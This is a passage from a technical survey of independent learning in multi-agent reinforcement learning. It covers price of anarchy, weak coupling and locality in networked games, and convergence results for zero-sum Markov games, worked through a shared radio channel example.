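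Games that fail this condition may still be socially concave, meaning that some weighted total of the rewards is concave and each agent's reward is convex in what the others do (Etesami 2022). In socially concave games, the time-averaged occupancy measures approach an equilibrium, even if the current policies don't. Two-player zero-sum games with independent states are socially concave. Etesami also proves that for any rewards, if the policies converge, their limit is an approximate equilibrium.

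### How much reward an equilibrium can lose

The equilibrium that learners reach may still give less total reward than other local policies would. The price of anarchy is the total reward in the worst equilibrium divided by the highest total that local policies can achieve. In the channel example with visible buffers, every agent sends as much as possible in equilibrium, and the total reward is 0.43 per step. If agent 2 stayed silent, the total would be 0.8, so the price of anarchy is 0.54.

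Zhang and colleagues give a test that needs only the rewards of a single round. Let $v$ be the total reward. The test looks for numbers $\lambda>0$ and $\mu\ge0$ such that, for any two joint choices of states and actions $(s,a)$ and $(s^*,a^*)$,

$$\sum_i\big[r_i(s,a)-r_i(s_i^*,s_{-i},a_i^*,a_{-i})\big]\ \le\ (1+\mu)\,v(s,a)-\lambda\,v(s^*,a^*).$$

If such numbers exist, the total reward at every equilibrium is at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the best total. The proof uses the independence of the agents' trajectories, so it also works with noisy local sensors. The channel example fails the test because the total reward is negative when all three agents send.

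A bound on the price of anarchy in each round may not hold for the whole game. In a counterexample from Zhang and colleagues, two agents each make one choice, and these choices determine all their later states. They earn 2 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and 1 if they differ. In one equilibrium, each agent independently chooses A with probability ¾, and they earn 1.75 on average. This is 7/16 of the best outcome, although the ratio is at least ½ in every round.

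### The two papers side by side

| | Jordan and Kamgarpour | Etesami, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Own state | Noisy signal | Seen exactly |
| Own transition probabilities | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rewards | Need a stage potential | Any for regret; variational stability for convergence |
| Play | Repeated episodes of $H$ steps | One continuing run |
| Forgetting the past | Beliefs must forget after every signal | States must mix under every stationary policy |
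| Exploration | Every signal possible, plus concentrability during the run | Every local state reachable, plus minimum shares |
| Coordination | Simultaneous updates after $T$ episodes | No synchronized episodes |
| Deviations | Any use of own signals and actions | Stationary policies |
| Guarantee | One good joint policy among $K$ | Average regret of $T^{-1/2}$; last iterate without a rate |
| Channel example with lost packets | Fails filter stability with a 90% sensor | Needs perfect sensors and packets that can expire |

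The two papers differ less in the deviations they allow than they appear to. In Etesami's setting, an agent's past states and actions carry no information about the other agents, so remembering them can't help it against stationary opponents. Only its past rewards could help, and neither paper allows deviations that depend on past rewards.

With noisy sensors, an agent can't run the October algorithm directly on its windows, because the next window generally depends on more than the current window and action. The occupancy equations therefore no longer describe the agent's long-run behaviour. When packets are retransmitted, even perfect sensors don't help, because a neighbour's packet affects whether an agent's own buffer empties.

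## Weak coupling and influence that fades with distance

The theorems for decoupled dynamics don't cover the channel with retransmission. Some coupled games, however, are close to decoupled. In others the coupling is strong, but each agent directly affects only its neighbours, so its effect on distant agents takes many steps to arrive. Both kinds of game have guarantees for agents that learn from local information, although "local" often includes the neighbours' states. The learning theorems below also assume that each agent sees its own state exactly.

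### The dependence level

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare a coupled game with the nearest game in which the agents evolve separately. The distance between the two is the dependence level:

$$\mathcal E=\min_{\hat P}\ \max_{s,a}\ \mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),\qquad \hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i\hat P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i).$$

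Here TV is the total variation distance. If $\mathcal E=0$, the agents' states already evolve separately.

In the channel example with retransmission, the dependence level is about 0.46. A separate model uses a single probability that an agent's buffer is full after it sends a packet, whether or not the packet collides. The true probability is 0.4 without a collision and 1 after a collision. The error is smallest with 0.79 for the end agents and 0.86 for agent 2, but the model is still off by 0.46 when all three agents send.

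With lost packets the dependence level is zero, but collisions still affect the rewards. In the basic model of Jin and colleagues, each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, and the team maximizes the total, so a dependence level of zero leaves unrelated single-agent problems. They allow for coupled rewards through a second number, which measures how far the total reward is from a sum of separate rewards. In the channel this number is 1.2, which is large relative to the total reward's range of −1.8 to 2.

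### Independent learning with a leftover error

Jin and colleagues analyse two algorithms in which each agent uses only its own state, action and reward. In independent Q-learning, every agent explores with a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and updates a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each of its states. After $K$ steps, each agent switches to the action with the highest estimate in each state. Because no agent changes its policy during training, one agent's learning can't affect the data another collects. In independent natural actor-critic, the agents alternate between estimating these values under their current policies and shifting probability towards the better actions.

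An agent's own states and actions generally don't form a Markov chain, so the usual proofs for Q-learning don't apply. The paper instead analyses the algorithm as if the agents were in the nearest separate game, where each one faces an ordinary decision problem, and then bounds the cost of the mismatch. With high probability, the policy $\pi_K$ that Q-learning produces satisfies

$$V^*-V(\pi_K)\ \le\ \tilde O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)+\frac{8n\gamma\,\mathcal E}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

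where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and factors that don't depend on $K$. The first term falls below $\epsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\epsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithms. The second never shrinks. For actor-critic it has $(1-\gamma)^4$ in the denominator, which makes it ten times larger at $\gamma=0.9$.

The target $V^*$ is the value of the best joint policy that sees every agent's state, which is a much more demanding benchmark than a Nash equilibrium or the best local policy. The theorem would therefore be strong if the second term were small.

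The second term is rarely small enough for the bound to be useful. With three agents and $\gamma=0.9$, it is $21{,}600\,\mathcal E$. Each agent earns at most 1 per step, so no policy can earn more than 30 in total, and the bound is vacuous once $\mathcal E$ exceeds about 0.0014. At the retransmission channel's dependence level, the bound on the team's loss is about 10,000.

Adding agents doesn't change the cut-off, because the bound and the largest possible return both grow in proportion to $n$. The bound is informative only if

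$$\mathcal E<\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{8\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ the limit is 0.0625, which a weakly coupled system might meet. The powers of $1-\gamma$ come from accumulated errors. An error in predicting the next state can throw off the estimate of future reward by up to $n/(1-\gamma)$. Such errors can occur at every step, which adds a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and acting greedily on the resulting estimates adds a third. A real system would lose that much only if the worst case occurred at each stage.

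For Q-learning, the fixed exploration policy must also keep reaching every joint state. The actor-critic theorem makes the stronger assumption that every joint policy visits every combination of joint state and action at least some fixed share of the time. No deterministic policy does that, so the agents must keep some randomness throughout.

### What the grouping experiment adds

Jin and colleagues also tested both algorithms on a small game with three agents, each with two states and two actions. An agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its state stays the same. Agents 1 and 2 always share the same state, which stays the same if they choose the same action and flips otherwise. Agent 3 moves to a random state, unless it is in state 0 and its action differs from agent 2's, in which case it always moves to state 1.

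Merging two of the three agents gives a single learner that sees both of their states and chooses both of their actions. There are three possible pairs to merge, and each gives a different level of dependence between the merged learner and the remaining agent.

| Merged agents | Dependence level in the paper | Level under the paper's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
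| 1 and 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

The middle column comes from comparison models that replace every uncertain move with a fair coin flip. The definition requires the closest separate model, which doesn't always use fair coin flips. For example, when agents 1 and 2 are merged, agent 3 leaves state 0 with probability ½ or 1, depending on agent 2. A model that uses 0.75 is off by only 0.25 in either case.

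Over 100 runs of 3,000 training steps each, both algorithms earned more when agents 1 and 2 were merged than with either of the other groupings. Q-learning came closer to the optimum than actor-critic in every grouping. The discount factor was 0.99, so even at a dependence level of 0.25 the leftover error in the Q-learning bound is nearly 20,000 times the largest possible return. The bound is too loose to be informative here, but the experiment shows that independent learning can work reasonably well at dependence levels far above the cut-off, and that it matters which agents learn together.

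The rules of the game explain much of this. The best possible total reward is 2.5 per step. A merged learner for agents 1 and 2 soon finds that matching their actions earns 2 per step, and agent 3 adds at least ⅓ even if it always picks the wrong action in state 0, so the total is at least 93% of the optimum. If agents 1 and 2 instead learn separately by Q-learning, each sees a partner that acts at random, so both of its own actions look equally good. The two agents may then settle on actions that never match and earn nothing.

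So the ordering fits the theory, but three groupings of one toy game can't establish that losses grow in proportion to $\mathcal E$. In a second experiment, by contrast, information that raised the dependence level improved results. The experiment simulated electric-vehicle charging, with agents arranged in a tree dividing a limited supply of power among the stations below them. Passing more information up the tree makes agents in the same layer more dependent on one another. In the three-agent version, full information gave slightly better results than averaged information or none. In the 15-agent version, where full information was too much to handle, Q-learning did best with averages.

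### Influence that moves one link per step

A small dependence level requires every interaction to be weak. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) allows strong interactions but requires them to follow a graph. In its basic model, an agent's next state depends on its neighbours' states and its own state and action. Its reward depends only on its own state and action, and its policy depends only on its own state. The agents maximize their average discounted reward.

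Let $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect if the game starts from joint state $s$ and joint action $a$ and everyone then follows $\pi$. Now change the starting states and actions of all agents more than $\kappa$ links away from agent $i$. The change can move at most one link closer at each step, so agent $i$'s state stays the same, in distribution, up to and including step $\kappa$. Only later rewards can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, then

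$$\big|Q_i^\pi(s,a)-Q_i^\pi(s',a')\big|\ \le\ \sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bar r=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

This is the exponential-decay property. It needs no assumption about the strength of the interactions, because even if influence travels down the line at full strength, the rewards are heavily discounted by the time it arrives. If each agent's own state and action also settle towards their long-run frequencies at a geometric rate $\mu$, the factor per link improves from $\gamma$ to $\gamma\mu$.

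In the channel with retransmission, neighbours' actions affect both rewards and transitions. The model allows this, but the reward already depends on the neighbours at the first step, so the exponent of $\gamma$ in the bound is one lower. In a long line of agents, a sender's reward ranges from −1.4 to 1, and the error is at most $2.4\gamma^\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. Bringing this bound below 0.1 requires $\kappa=6$ links if $\gamma=0.5$ and $\kappa=53$ if $\gamma=0.9$, which exceeds the width of most networks.

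Policies that read neighbours' states also have the decay property, as *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) shows for transitions that depend only on the agent's own action. With retransmission, such policies would let influence cross two links per step, so it would fade only by a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$ per link. Recent work such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still builds on the original discount-based argument.

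### Why a neighbourhood is enough

If distant agents barely affect $Q_i$, agent $i$ can average over their states and actions and keep a table only for its $\kappa$-hop neighbourhood, the agents at most $\kappa$ links away. Any way of averaging gives a truncated value $\hat Q_i$ within the decay bound of the true $Q_i$.

The saving can be large. Twenty agents with two states and two actions each have about a trillion joint state-action combinations, whereas a two-hop neighbourhood on a line has five agents and 1,024 combinations. The saving shrinks as the neighbourhood gets larger. A neighbourhood of six hops on a line, or only two on a square grid, has 13 agents and about 67 million combinations.

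The Scalable Actor Critic algorithm of Qu and colleagues works in rounds:

1. The agents hold their policies fixed for an episode. Each one updates $\hat Q_i$ from its own rewards and the states and actions in its $\kappa$-hop neighbourhood.
2. Each agent collects the estimates $\hat Q_j$ of the agents within $\kappa$ links, because its actions affect their rewards as well as its own.
3. It changes its policy in the direction that raises the sum of these estimates.

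The agents need a lot of communication during training but none afterward, since each policy uses only the agent's own state. With $\kappa=0$ the algorithm becomes ordinary independent learning, and the error bound is $\bar r\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\bar r=1$ the bound is 9, while the largest possible discounted return is 10, so the decay property provides almost no guarantee for agents that learn alone.

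The algorithm finds a joint policy at which the gradient of the team's reward is close to zero, with an error that shrinks like $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. This policy could be a poor local optimum. The proof also assumes that the agents keep reaching every combination of states and actions in each neighbourhood. The frequency guaranteed for every combination can't exceed one over the number of combinations, which grows with $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ reduces the truncation error but slows learning.

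### Localized actor-critic for agents with their own goals

The method also works in some games where each agent pursues its own reward. *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single potential function of a Markov potential game with one function $\Phi_i$ per agent. Each $\Phi_i$ has to match the gains only of agents within $\kappa_G$ links of agent $i$. An ordinary Markov potential game is a special case, because every agent can use the same function.

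With $\kappa_G=0$ every game satisfies the definition, since $\Phi_i$ can be agent $i$'s own value. The definition is restrictive when $\kappa_G$ is at least 1. The lost-packets channel still satisfies it, but the channel with retransmission does not. As in the two-step game above, the interaction between two neighbours' actions affects each neighbour's value by a different amount, so no shared function can match both agents' gains.

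Each policy again depends on the agent's own state alone, but the agent needs more to train it. To estimate the value of its own actions, it uses the states of all agents within $\kappa_c$ links. It doesn't need their actions, because it estimates an average over them. If rewards depend on agents up to $\kappa_r$ links away, leaving out everyone beyond $\kappa_c$ causes an error of at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{\kappa_c-\kappa_r+1}}{1-\gamma},\qquad \kappa_c\ge\kappa_r.$$

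An agent in the channel would therefore need to receive at least its neighbours' buffer states at every training step. Zhou and colleagues call the method independent learning, but an agent that sees only its own buffer can't run it. In the lost-packets channel, one hop is enough for an exact answer, because an agent's value under fixed policies depends only on the agent and its neighbours. The general bound on the error is still 18 at $\gamma=0.9$.

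The guarantee bounds the Nash gap averaged over $M$ rounds of policy updates. Part of the bound shrinks to zero as $M$ grows, at a rate of $M^{-1/2}$ with exact gradients and $M^{-1/4}$ with sampled data. With sampled data, reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples. Four other errors remain however long the agents train, and they come from ignoring distant agents, exploration, approximating the values with linear functions, and using potential functions that match agents' gains only locally.

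Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first finite-sample bound for competitive games that doesn't depend on the number of agents. That number is absent from the main rate, but it affects the constant $D$, which is one over the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any *joint* state. Each policy's shares sum to 1, so $D$ is at least the number of joint states. For twenty binary buffers, $D$ is over a million, and bringing $D\,M^{-1/4}$ below 0.1 takes about $10^{28}$ rounds. The bound on the exploration error also grows with the number of agents.

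The proof also assumes that, throughout training, every agent keeps at least some fixed probability on its best actions in every state. Nobody can check this before the run, and noisy gradients can push the probability towards zero. Zhou and colleagues say they make the assumption for convenience in the proof and hope to remove it.

### Long-run average rewards

Without discounting, the argument for exponential decay fails, because a delayed effect counts as much as an immediate one. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, point out that graph colouring and other NP-hard problems can be encoded in such networks, so decay can't hold in general. They restore it by limiting how strongly agents interact. Let $C_{ij}$ be the most that a change at agent $j$ can alter the distribution of agent $i$'s next state, in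 total variation. If every row of this matrix sums to at most $\rho<1$, influence fades by a factor of $\rho$ per link. With discounting, the factor is $\gamma\rho$.

Chakraborty and colleagues improve on this test by separating the environment from the policies. They use three matrices. $E^{\mathrm s}$ measures how strongly one agent's state affects another's next state when all actions stay fixed, and $E^{\mathrm a}$ does the same for actions when all states stay fixed. $\Pi(\pi)$ measures how sharply each agent's action probabilities react to a change in someone's state. Together they bound the influence within one step:

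$$H^\pi=E^{\mathrm s}+E^{\mathrm a}\,\Pi(\pi).$$

The influence after $t$ steps is then at most $(H^\pi)^t$, since each further step multiplies by the same matrix. These powers shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius of $H^\pi$, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1. Row sums below 1 guarantee this but aren't necessary. The paper's example is

$$H^\pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad (H^\pi)^t=0.6^t\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\t&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

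The second row sums to 1.2, so the row-sum test fails, but both eigenvalues are 0.6, so the spectral test passes. Agent 1 influences agent 2, but agent 2 does not influence agent 1, so the influence dies out because it can't circulate between them.

The factor $t$ in the lower corner slows the decay at first. Chakraborty and colleagues write that truncating the calculation at $\kappa=10$ leaves an error below 0.01. But if each agent's state can change the reward by 1, the omitted terms add up to about 0.12, and getting below 0.01 takes $\kappa=16$. The decay is still exponential, but the eigenvalue alone doesn't determine how large $\kappa$ must be.

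The designer can control $\Pi(\pi)$. In a softmax policy, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{g/\tau}$, where $g$ is the action's score and $\tau$ is the temperature. If a change in one agent's state moves another agent's scores by at most $L$, the second agent's action probabilities move by at most $L/(2\tau)$. A higher temperature therefore weakens indirect influence, but it also makes behaviour more random and lowers reward. Raising the temperature can't help if $E^{\mathrm s}$ alone has a spectral radius of 1 or more.

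This happens in the channel with retransmission. Suppose each agent ignores its sensor and decides whether to transmit by tossing a coin. The policies then don't depend on any observation, so $\Pi(\pi)=0$ and $H^\pi=E^{\mathrm s}$. The left matrix below is $E^{\mathrm s}$, and its spectral radius is 1.45.

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.6&0\\0.6&0.6&0.6\\0&0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.15&0\\0.15&0.525&0.15\\0&0.15&0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

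The test fails even though influence fades in this system, because each entry of $E^{\mathrm s}$ is computed for the worst joint action, as if neighbours always transmitted at the same time. Averaging over the coin tosses instead gives the right-hand matrix, which has spectral radius 0.70, and the same proof works with it.

Even when packets are lost, the system can fail the test. If agents transmit whenever a 90% accurate sensor reads "full", each diagonal entry of $H^\pi$ is $0.6+0.6\times0.8=1.08$, although no agent influences another's buffer. A full buffer is more likely to stay full if the agent waits, but a full buffer also makes the agent more likely to transmit. These two effects nearly cancel, but the test adds them. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of locality, but failing it is only weak evidence against locality.

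Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a policy update based on truncated values improves the average reward, apart from an error that shrinks exponentially with $\kappa$. The update changes one agent at a time and takes the truncated values as given. Computing them can require global information, so the result doesn't yet give an algorithm the agents could run on their own.

### Good local policies and learners that find them

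Locality results can show how much reward the agents give up by acting on local information, or whether learners will find the best policy that local information allows. These are separate questions, and their answers differ for the lost-packets channel with visible buffers.

| Who does what | Total reward per step |
|---|---|
| Agent 2 sees all three buffers and sends only when both neighbours' buffers are empty; agents 1 and 3 always send | 1.03 |
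| Each agent sees only its own buffer; agents 1 and 3 always send and agent 2 stays silent | 0.80 |
| Each agent sees only its own buffer and maximizes its own reward | 0.43 |

The drop from 1.03 to 0.80 is the loss from relying on local information when the agents have no memory or clock. The drop from 0.80 to 0.43 is the equilibrium loss calculated earlier, which comes from agent 2's incentive to send, not from a lack of information.

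*Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, ICML 2026) studies how much worse a team performs when its agents have only local information. Each agent's policy can depend on the states of all agents within $m$ links. If a matrix of influences between agents meets a stability condition similar to the row-sum test, the best such policy falls short of the global optimum by an amount that shrinks exponentially with $m$. In the channel, going from $m=0$ to $m=1$ lets agent 2 use its neighbours' idle steps. The theorem shows that good local policies exist but doesn't provide a way to learn them.

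Finding good local policies can be tractable for a planner who knows the model. Qu and Li, in *Exploiting Fast Decaying and Locality in Multi-Agent MDP with Tree Dependence Structure*, consider agents with two states and two actions on a tree in which influence flows only from parent to child. Each agent has four deterministic local policies, so $n$ agents have $4^n$ combinations. The method estimates each agent's reward from its own policy and those of its nearest $k$ ancestors, which leaves at most $4^{k+1}$ combinations per agent. It then works through the tree from the leaves to the root. If influence decays by a factor $\rho$ per link, the estimated average reward per agent is off by at most a constant times $\rho^k$. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a learning method for general graphs, using policies that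 may depend on distant agents, but less as the distance grows.

Independent learners may still miss a good local policy, either because it isn't an equilibrium when each maximizes its own reward, as in the table, or because they share a reward but stop at a worse local optimum. In this channel, a shared reward would be enough for them to find the good policy. If each agent received the total reward after every step and followed its gradient, the end agents would always gain by sending more, since agent 2 can't send often enough to outweigh the benefit. Once they sent enough, agent 2 would do better by sending less, and all three would end up at 0.80 without exchanging a message.

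## Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, unlike one with a shared reward, the agents' rewards always add up to zero, so one agent can gain only at another's expense. Despite this conflict, some of the strongest results on independent learners are for zero-sum games.

### Why opposed interests help

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game where both players see the state, all Nash equilibria give a player the same value, and player 1's strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with player 2's strategy from any other. The players therefore don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. Agreement can matter in games that aren't zero-sum. For example, if two radio nodes share a channel and each expects the other to stay silent, both transmit and their signals interfere.

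The game also breaks up into small one-shot games. Let $w(s)$ be a guess at what player 1 can secure from state $s$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With this guess in place of the future, a joint action $a=(a_1,a_2)$ in state $s$ is worth

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_1(s,a)+\gamma\,(P_aw)(s)$$

to player 1, where $P_a$ is the transition operator. Each state therefore has its own payoff matrix, with player 1's actions as rows and player 2's as columns. Solving each matrix gives a new guess, and every round of this shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$. With general rewards the procedure can fail, because a one-shot game may have several equilibria with different values.

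Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, uses this split to bound the gap, which here adds up both players' possible gains:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\Delta+B).$$

$\Delta$ is the largest gap in any of the one-shot games, and $B$ is the largest difference between $w(s)$ and the value of the matrix that $w$ produces at $s$. Learners have to shrink both, but they can solve the one-shot games only if those games stay fixed, and the games change whenever $w$ changes.

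### Gradient steps that spiral

Plain gradient learning fails to converge even in matching pennies, which has only one state. If $x$ and $y$ are the players' probabilities of heads, player 1 earns $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ on average. When both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, each step multiplies the squared distance of $(x,y)$ from equilibrium by $1+16\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.05$, the squared distance grows by 4% per step, so $(x,y)$ spirals outwards until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

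Three changes repair this:

- **Looking ahead.** In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure the gradient there and apply it from where they started. At the same step size, the squared distance shrinks by 3.8% per step.
- **Regularization.** A small penalty for moving away from random play pulls both players inwards. With a penalty of $\frac12(x-\frac12)^2$ for player 1 and the same for player 2, the squared distance shrinks by 5.8%. In most games such a penalty also shifts the equilibrium, so it has to fade over time.
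- **Two speeds.** If player 2 learns much faster, it stays close to its best reply. Player 1 then earns about $-|2x-1|$, which peaks at ½, so player 1 climbs towards equilibrium while player 2 keeps switching between heads and tails.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that learning at two different speeds is enough in zero-sum Markov games that stop with some positive probability at every step. As in the example, the guarantee is one-sided. A policy picked at random from those the slow player goes through is close to optimal against the worst opponent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the fast player. The step sizes are proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and $\epsilon^6$, so at $\epsilon=0.1$ the slow player learns about 30,000 times more slowly, ignoring constant factors. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game, but it also depends on how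 hard some states are to reach.

Convergence of look-ahead methods such as extragradient is harder to prove in games with states. The usual proof needs a condition similar to variational stability, and Daskalakis and colleagues show that this condition fails even in a one-state game whose chance of stopping depends on the actions. The extragradient method still converged in their experiments, and they left the proof as an open problem.

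### Learning from one's own payoffs

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, put both speeds inside each player, so nobody has to agree on who is slow. At every step, a player does the following:

1. It picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is its estimate for that action in the current state and $\tau$ is a temperature.
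2. It moves that estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It divides the step size by the action's probability, so that estimates for rare actions don't lag behind.
3. It moves its value for the current state in the same way, but much more slowly.

Since the values barely change, both players effectively face a fixed one-shot game in each state. The values converge to the equilibrium values, and weighted averages of the players' past strategies converge to an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It assumes that the temperature falls to zero and that every state stays reachable whatever the players do. A buffer that stays full as long as its owner waits would violate the reachability condition.

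If the temperature stops at a positive value instead, a weaker reachability condition is enough, but an error remains. With two actions per player and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound guarantees that neither player can gain more than 0.1 only if the final temperature is about $10^{-5}$ or lower.

*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a convergence rate for a similar method. The method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors and a bias from the smoothing.

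Zhang's October 2026 method makes the players' current policies converge. It freezes the value estimates until every state has supplied at least one transition, so even a rarely visited state gets a policy update before its one-shot game changes. Each player then moves the value estimates by a small, capped amount towards a running average of recent results. A regularizer keeps all action probabilities away from zero and fades more slowly when the value estimates lag.

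In all four of these papers, each player learns from the state, its own actions and its own rewards.

| Work | Agreement on roles | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | One player must be slow | Random iterate of the slow player | Polynomial |
| Sayin and colleagues | None | Values and weighted average strategies | None |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Approximate equilibrium with a leftover bias | About $1/\epsilon^2$ samples |
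| Zhang | None | Current policies, at all times at once | $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms |

The best earlier rate in Zhang's setting, by Cai and colleagues in 2023, was slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. Halving the bound now takes 16 times as many steps instead of more than 512 times. The constants are still large. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{(A+B)(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions, and $L$ bounds the expected number of steps from any state to any other under any stationary policies. With two actions each, $L=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, getting the bound down to 0.1 takes about $3\times10^{16}$ steps, before constants and logarithms. The number of states seems to be missing from the formula, but it is hidden in $L$. With $S$ states, some state comes up at most $1/S$ of the time, so returning to it takes at least $S$ steps on average and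 $L$ is at least $S-1$.

The exponent of ¼ may be hard to improve. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard et al., 2026) proves that in one-shot zero-sum games, players who see only their own payoffs can't make their current strategies converge faster than $T^{-1/4}$, whereas their average strategies can reach $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average strategies and 100 million for the current ones. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) removes this difference by letting each player see the other's actions.

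### Equilibrium collapse on a network

Zero-sum games can have more than two players. Suppose agents 1 and 3 on the line 1–2–3 always have a packet to send and choose between frequencies A and B, while agent 2 is a jammer that also chooses one. Each sender earns 1 if its frequency differs from the jammer's and loses 1 if they match. The jammer's reward is the negative of the senders' total.

This is a zero-sum polymatrix game. Each agent's payoff is a sum over its edges, and all the payoffs together add up to zero:

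$$u_i(a)=\sum_{j\sim i}u_{ij}(a_i,a_j),\qquad \sum_iu_i(a)=0.$$

The two payoffs on a single edge don't have to cancel, as long as the total does.

In such games, no-regret learners reach a Nash equilibrium on average. Let $\sigma$ be a CCE, and let $\pi$ be the product policy in which each agent keeps its own action frequencies from $\sigma$ but randomizes independently. If agent $i$ deviates to a fixed action, its payoff depends on each neighbour separately, so it earns the same against $\sigma$ as against $\pi$. Since no deviation from a CCE pays,

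$$\sum_i\max_{a_i'}u_i(a_i',\pi_{-i})\ \le\ \sum_iu_i(\sigma)=0=\sum_iu_i(\pi).$$

Each agent's best reply to $\pi$ earns that agent at least as much as $\pi$ does. Summed over agents, the best-reply payoffs cannot exceed the total payoff under $\pi$, so no best reply earns more and $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium. Researchers call this result equilibrium collapse.

Equilibrium collapse can fail when rewards don't sum to zero. In the two-node channel, the public coin has each node send half the time. If the nodes did this independently, either could gain by always sending, so their strategies would not be a Nash equilibrium.

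The jammer game has many equilibria. The jammer must pick each frequency half the time, but the senders only need their probabilities of picking A to add up to 1. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) finds that multiple equilibria are common in zero-sum polymatrix games. It also notes that several proofs of fast convergence in zero-sum games assume a unique equilibrium.

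### Who may control the transitions

In a Markov game, an agent's deviation also affects which state comes next. Collapse requires that this effect, too, depend only on each agent's separate action frequencies. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, guarantee this by assuming that a single agent controls the transition in each state, though that agent may differ between states. Two-player zero-sum games don't need this assumption, because each player has only one opponent and so faces only one set of action frequencies.

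Their counterexample shows that equilibrium collapse can fail when agents jointly control the transition. Two agents each earn 0.05 whenever they choose "take", and a third agent with no choices loses the same amount. If both take at the first step, both lose 0.5 at the second. If a fresh public coin decides at each step which of them takes, each earns 0.05 on average over the two steps, and neither gains by deviating. If each instead takes independently half the time, both sometimes take at the first step, and each earns about −0.08 on average. An agent could earn 0.05 by passing first and taking second, so independent play isn't an equilibrium. Every reward here is pairwise, so the transition alone prevents collapse.

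Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, allow several controllers if their influences add up:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{j\in C}w_j(s)\,P_j(s'\mid s,a_j).$$

The state changes as if one controller were drawn at random and only that agent's action determined the next state. The set $C$ of possible controllers may contain only agents linked to all the others. For games with more than two players, Park and colleagues prove that this condition, together with pairwise rewards, is necessary and sufficient for the pairwise structure to hold for every possible estimate of future values.

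On the line 1–2–3, only agent 2 is linked to all the others. The jammer game still qualifies if the jammer runs on a battery that drains when it jams and charges when it rests. The usual packet buffers don't qualify, even when collisions destroy packets. Two full buffers both become empty with probability 0.36 if both agents transmit and with probability 0 otherwise, and no sum of the agents' separate effects can produce these probabilities. Agents whose states evolve independently therefore fail the condition, although it seems to describe them.

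If those agents' rewards are pairwise and sum to zero, their long-run average rewards are also pairwise and zero-sum as functions of the occupancy measures. The game is then socially concave, and Etesami's earlier result on time averages applies if its other assumptions hold.

The collapse result also requires the CCE to be Markov, though it may depend on the step. V-learning's output depends on which past episodes the agents draw, so the result doesn't cover it in network games. SPoCMAR's output meets the requirement, so after training each agent could play its own marginal action frequencies in each state without a shared random seed.

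### The shape of the network

Infinite-horizon games are harder, because a stationary policy must use the same rule at every step. Park and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard at a discount factor of ½ if the network contains a triangle or a path of four agents. The only connected networks without either are stars, where every link goes to one central agent.

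The proof for triangles starts with a hard two-player game with arbitrary rewards and adds a third player who has no choices and whose reward is the negative of the other two players' total. The resulting game is zero-sum and just as hard as the original.

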